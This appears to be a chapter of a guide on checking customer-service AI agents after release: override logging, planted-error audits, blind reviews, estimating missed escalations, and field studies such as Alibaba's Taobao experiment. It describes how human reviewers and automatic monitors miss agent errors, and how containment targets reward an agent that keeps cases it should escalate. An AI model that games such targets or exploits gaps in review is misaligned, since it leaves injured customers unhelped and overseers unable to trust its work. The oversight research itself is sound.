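It is tempting to run fewer tests when the model stays the same, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows the risk. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around the models in its coding tool, and each made the tool worse for some users:

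- It lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. After complaints, it reversed the change about a month later.
- It tried to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug.
- It told the model to write shorter messages. Weeks of testing found no decline, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

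Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the tool's main instructions. Based on the second fault, the shop could also test a scenario in which a customer leaves halfway through a refund and returns an hour later.

Running every test after each small edit would be slow and expensive. Song's solution is to run 5–15% of the test cases during development and the full set before release. The smaller set always includes every safety scenario, every scenario for the rule being changed, and failures the team has fixed. These tests run on the same model as the live agent, because a cheaper one may follow the instructions differently.

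## Tracking human overrides and missed escalations after release

Live cases don't come with an expected result, so after release the team has to learn about mistakes from what people do. The team can count the corrections staff make to the agent's work. But staff don't see missed escalations, so the team has to look for those.

### What to log

The log should let someone reconstruct what the agent knew, what it did and what people changed. For the invented shop, each case needs these entries:

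| What to record | What it helps the team find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the agent, model and policy text | Which change a fault began with |
| Passages that `search_policy` returned | Whether the agent lacked the rule or misapplied it |
| Tool calls, arguments and results, including blocked calls | Whether the agent's messages were true |
| Reason for escalation, or "none" | Which triggers work and which never fire |
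| What the person saw and did, and how long it took | Whether the review could have caught a mistake |
| Why the person did it | Whether the agent, the policy or new information caused the change |
| Later contacts, complaints and reversed refunds | Which closed cases to reopen |

An override happens when a person changes, rejects or takes over the agent's work. The person's reason matters because the agent may have been right. For example, a clerk might refund a kettle on day 31 as a favour after the agent correctly refused under a 30-day limit. If the log contains only the refund, a developer could mistake the refusal for an error and teach the agent to ignore the limit. A short menu of reasons is enough for most cases: the agent broke a rule, the policy was unclear, the customer added information, or the clerk made an exception.

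### Four kinds of override

Each kind of override needs its own denominator, because people have a chance to make it in different cases. The invented shop's figures for one month could be:

| Override | Example | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | A clerk changes a proposed $92 refund to $84 | Proposals that clerks reviewed | 48 of 800 (6.0%) |
| Rejection | A clerk refuses a proposed refund | Proposals that clerks reviewed | 24 of 800 (3.0%) |
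| Takeover | A supervisor steps into a chat that the agent is handling | Chats that supervisors watched | 90 of 2,000 (4.5%) |
| Later reversal | Someone cancels a refund that the agent has paid | Refunds paid at least 30 days ago | 15 of 3,000 (0.5%) |

Dividing all 177 overrides by the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations would give a rate of only 1.8%, even though clerks changed or refused 9% of the proposals they checked. The combined rate would fall to 1.4% if clerks reviewed half as many proposals, without any improvement in the agent. Reversals need a waiting period because there has been little time for problems to appear with a refund paid yesterday.

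### When a low override rate is bad news

A rejection rate can be low because reviewers miss defects. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited debt cases from a Los Angeles court in which the creditor had asked to win because the debtor hadn't responded. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, but six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. No AI system had prepared these cases. The court's staff had about four minutes to check each one against over a dozen requirements.

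The same ambiguity arises when people review an agent. Suppose clerks in the invented shop override 2% of the agent's proposals. The agent could be wrong 2% of the time, with clerks catching every mistake, or wrong 10% of the time, with clerks catching one in five.

Experiments suggest that people often miss an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A shop should therefore choose reviewers who know its refund rules well, even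 if they have never worked with an agent.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's attention can fade quickly while the agent is doing well.

Errors of judgement are harder to catch than typing errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People corrected 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke one of the written rules for the task. Misapplied rules are the mistakes a refund clerk most needs to catch. The exact rates depend heavily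 on the tables chosen, because the seven tables that counted towards the results contained only four errors.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference in that experiment. When people had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, and accuracy barely changed. If the shop's clerks must fill in a long form for each rejection, the override rate may fall for the same reason.

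Field data are harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify both changes, and the study didn't directly measure the code's quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in how reviewers behaved, but no decline in the language of their comments.

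Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time, because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to check it. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skill in the underlying work. In the shop, clerks could handle some refunds from start to finish each week.

People can also review AI output well if they have the right evidence. Worledge and colleagues gave half of 66 law students an assistant that recommended a decision on each legal requirement and quoted the relevant lines of the case file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that students working alone would probably have avoided. They had up to ten minutes per case, much longer than the court's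 staff had. However, a new interface tested in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, helped people find an agent's errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Planted errors and blind second reviews

A team can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors among the proposals they check. In the invented shop, software occasionally alters a proposal by changing the amount, picking the wrong order or applying the wrong rule. It cancels the altered proposal after the clerk has decided, so no money moves. Clerks should know about the planted errors, but not which proposals contain them.

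Suppose the clerks catch 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20%. If their real override rate is 2% and every override is correct, the agent's error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.20 = 10%. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from 10% to 34%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 6% and 20%. The estimate also assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the shop planted only typing errors, it would probably overestimate the share of real errors its clerks catch.

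Blind second reviews can find errors that nobody thought to plant. A second clerk decides the case using the customer's messages and the records, without seeing the agent's proposal or the first clerk's decision. A sample of 200 approved proposals should contain about 16 wrong ones (8%) if the agent is wrong 10% of the time and clerks catch a fifth of its mistakes, but none if the agent is wrong 2% of the time and clerks catch every mistake. A third person settles disagreements, because the second clerk can be wrong too.

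The second reviewer shouldn't see the agent's answer because it is likely to influence them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two best answers helped when the model was right, but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 questions the model got wrong.

The shop should also test the whole chain of review. If an automatic monitor chooses which proposals reach a clerk, the shop should insert some planted errors before the monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers that counts monitoring gaps, monitor failures and human reviewer failures together. It also recommends measuring how long it takes to review and fix a problem, since a surge of flags can overwhelm the reviewers.

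Yu and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers attentive by rotating them, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing each reviewer their approval rate next to the defects that appeared later. They didn't test these measures, but a team that already plants errors can easily check whether the measures help reviewers catch more of them.

### Estimating missed escalations

Reading every escalated case shows how many transfers were necessary, but to find missed escalations, the team has to sample the cases the agent kept.

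Suppose the invented shop's agent kept 100,000 cases over most of a year. Software flagged 5,000 of them because of a warning sign, such as a later complaint. Staff read a random sample of each group:

| Group | Kept cases | Cases read | Missed escalations found | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 380 |
| Flagged | 5,000 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 400 |
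| All | 100,000 | 800 | 26 | | 780 |

If the agent also made 3,200 correct escalations in that period, its escalation recall was

3,200 ÷ (3,200 + 780) = 80%.

The team must calculate misses for each group separately. Pooling the samples would give 26 misses in 800 cases, or 3,250 in 100,000, which is four times too high because flagged cases are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

The estimate of 780 is very uncertain, mainly because it depends on two misses in the ordinary sample. Each of those represents 190 cases, while a miss in the flagged sample represents about 17. The 95% interval runs from roughly 400 to 1,800 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 64% to 89%. The shop couldn't tell from these samples whether recall had fallen from 80% to 75%. Reading another 1,500 ordinary cases would lower the standard error from about 280 misses to 155.

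The flagged sample is more useful for finding examples to learn from, since it produced 24 of the 26 misses. The ordinary sample is still essential for estimating how many misses have no warning sign. Here, nearly half of the estimated misses had none.

Readers' mistakes also matter when misses are this rare. If readers wrongly called one ordinary case in 250 a missed escalation, the sample of 500 would contain two false misses. A second person should confirm each reported miss. An LLM judge could read all 95,000 ordinary cases and flag more possible misses, but people would still have to sample the cases it cleared, and any miss rate based on its verdicts would have to be corrected for its errors.

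Some escalation triggers can be checked without sampling. The shop can search its payment records for every refund above $100 that the agent paid without handing over to a person. Readers can then concentrate on the triggers that depend on what the customer wrote, such as injuries, fraud, legal threats and requests for a person.

### Choosing warning signs

Good warning signs are much more common among missed escalations than among other cases. The shop could flag a kept case if:

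- the customer contacts the shop again about the same problem and reaches a person
- she complains or disputes the payment with her bank
- someone reverses the agent's refund
- she stops replying straight after a refusal
- the agent tried the same tool call several times and failed.

Repeat contact is too common to be the only flag. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that 43% of the Alibaba chats it studied, nearly all handled by people, led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. At that rate, the shop would flag 43,000 of its 100,000 cases. Complaints and reversed refunds are rarer, but they can arrive weeks later, so the team should wait before drawing its sample.

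All these signs depend on somebody noticing a problem. A customer who mentions a burn, gets her $64 and never writes again leaves no sign, even though the next buyer of the kettle could be burned too.

### The Alibaba field experiment

The Alibaba study is the most detailed evidence on what happens when people take over from a customer-service agent. It appeared in 2026 but describes an August 2024 experiment covering 680,676 chats on the shopping platform Taobao. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an agent and 345 to work without one. The agent could handle only standard issues, which made up 5.8% of chats. Supervisors could step in whenever they wanted, and monitoring software also transferred a chat to them if the issue exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors still handled all other chats themselves.

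On the standard issues, chats were about 15% shorter for workers with the agent, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts didn't change significantly. On the other chats, in which the agent took no part, ratings rose by 0.09 points, possibly because workers with an agent switched away from those chats less often. Since Alibaba assigned workers at random, these overall comparisons are strong evidence of the agent's effects.

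The researchers then compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software transferred a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software transferred a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor took over | 1,362 | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
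| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper gives the durations as differences in logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

Workers also seemed to try less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, and an LLM judge rated them less proactive. The researchers suggest workers made less effort because they thought the customer was lost. These transfers also came late in the chat, so there may have been less left to discuss.

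However, the differences between escalation types are weaker evidence than the overall results, because Alibaba didn't randomly assign the type. The researchers matched chats on the kind of issue, the customer's first message and other details of the customer and worker. But every customer in the frustrated group became upset later in the chat, while many in the matched chats never did, so the frustrated group's ratings would probably be lower even if the workers had handled every takeover perfectly. To learn whether earlier takeovers help, a company could randomly vary how readily its software transfers a frustrated customer.

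The agent was also an early one. A current agent would probably need fewer technical transfers, so the mix of cases reaching staff may be quite different now.

The last row of the table is a reason not to use ratings alone to find missed escalations. When nobody took over, ratings were much lower, but customers were no more likely to return with the same issue. The researchers think customers disliked how the agent communicated. Only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating, so ratings would also miss many dissatisfied customers.

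### From a live failure to a new test

Suppose a reviewer finds a flagged case from the invented shop in which a customer wrote that the kettle's lid came off "and I've been at the walk-in clinic all morning". The agent refunded her and closed the case. The shop first contacts her and alerts its product safety team, then turns the case into a scenario and runs it several times to see how often the current agent makes the same mistake.

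What the shop changes depends on the cause:

| Cause | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't recognise an injury without words like "burn" | Add the scenario, paired with a customer who bought the kettle for the clinic where she works, then revise the agent's instructions |
| The policy doesn't say whether an injury to a visitor counts | The policy owner corrects the passage, and the team updates the expected results |
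| The software that triggers transfers checks only the first message | Change the trigger to check every message, then rerun all handover scenarios |

The team should also search the log for similar cases that the agent kept instead of handing to a person, because other injured customers may need help. The new scenario stays in the suite after the fix, with a link to the original case so that nobody later deletes it as unrealistic.

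Airbnb built a larger version of this loop, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, a paper from the industry track of the EMNLP conference. The "agent" in the title is the human support worker. For each customer message, a language model suggested two replies, and the worker recorded four things:

- which reply was better
- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
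- which necessary information was missing.

Forty workers in the United States did this for more than 5,000 live cases, about 11 a day each. Airbnb used their answers to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Updates took weeks, down from three months under the old process, in which people labelled past cases separately from customer service. The share of relevant documents among the top 75 search results rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, compared with 67.0% after training on the old kind of labels. Workers' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%.

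The comparison with the old labels probably favours the new system, because the test set came from the same live process as the new training data. The study was short and covered only English. In the study's separate test of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with workers' notes on missing information 76.5% of the time when the workers wrote them during the conversation, but only 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. Timing made little difference for the other three questions. The invented shop could therefore ask a clerk to name a missing policy passage at once and leave everything else until the customer has gone.

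Workers' preferences can also be misleading. Training on the replies they clearly preferred made the model's replies more helpful but its citations less accurate. Training only on preferred replies that workers had also adopted corrected the drop in citation accuracy and kept some of the gain in helpfulness. Adoption can therefore be better evidence than preference, which is another reason to log both.

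Customers and ordinary users give much less feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for an assistant that serves over 30,000 NVIDIA employees, and lists limited user feedback and privacy constraints among the difficulties. A company that waits for users to report failures will probably hear about only a few of them.

### Targets that reward missed escalations

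Many companies set a target for containment, the share of cases that the agent finishes without a person. A missed escalation counts as a success on this measure. If the invented shop's agent had kept the 3,200 cases it correctly escalated, containment would have risen by about 3 percentage points and escalation recall would have fallen from 80% to zero.

In Nubank's live tests, Alcobaça and colleagues measured the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person. This measure has a similar weakness. Nubank's recommendation score can reveal an agent that frustrates people, but it can miss a case that should have been escalated, because a customer with a burned hand who gets a quick refund may still recommend the shop.

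Pay can also discourage staff from taking over from an agent. At Alibaba, a quality bonus multiplied workers' pay for the chats they handled alone. For chats the agent could handle, workers were paid by the number of chats, regardless of who finished them. A worker who took over from the agent and spent 20 minutes calming a customer earned no more for that chat than one who let the agent close it.

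A better target counts a correct escalation as a success and a missed one as a failure. The shop could set a maximum for missed escalations, then choose the version that stays below it with the least staff time. Versions with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of staff time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.
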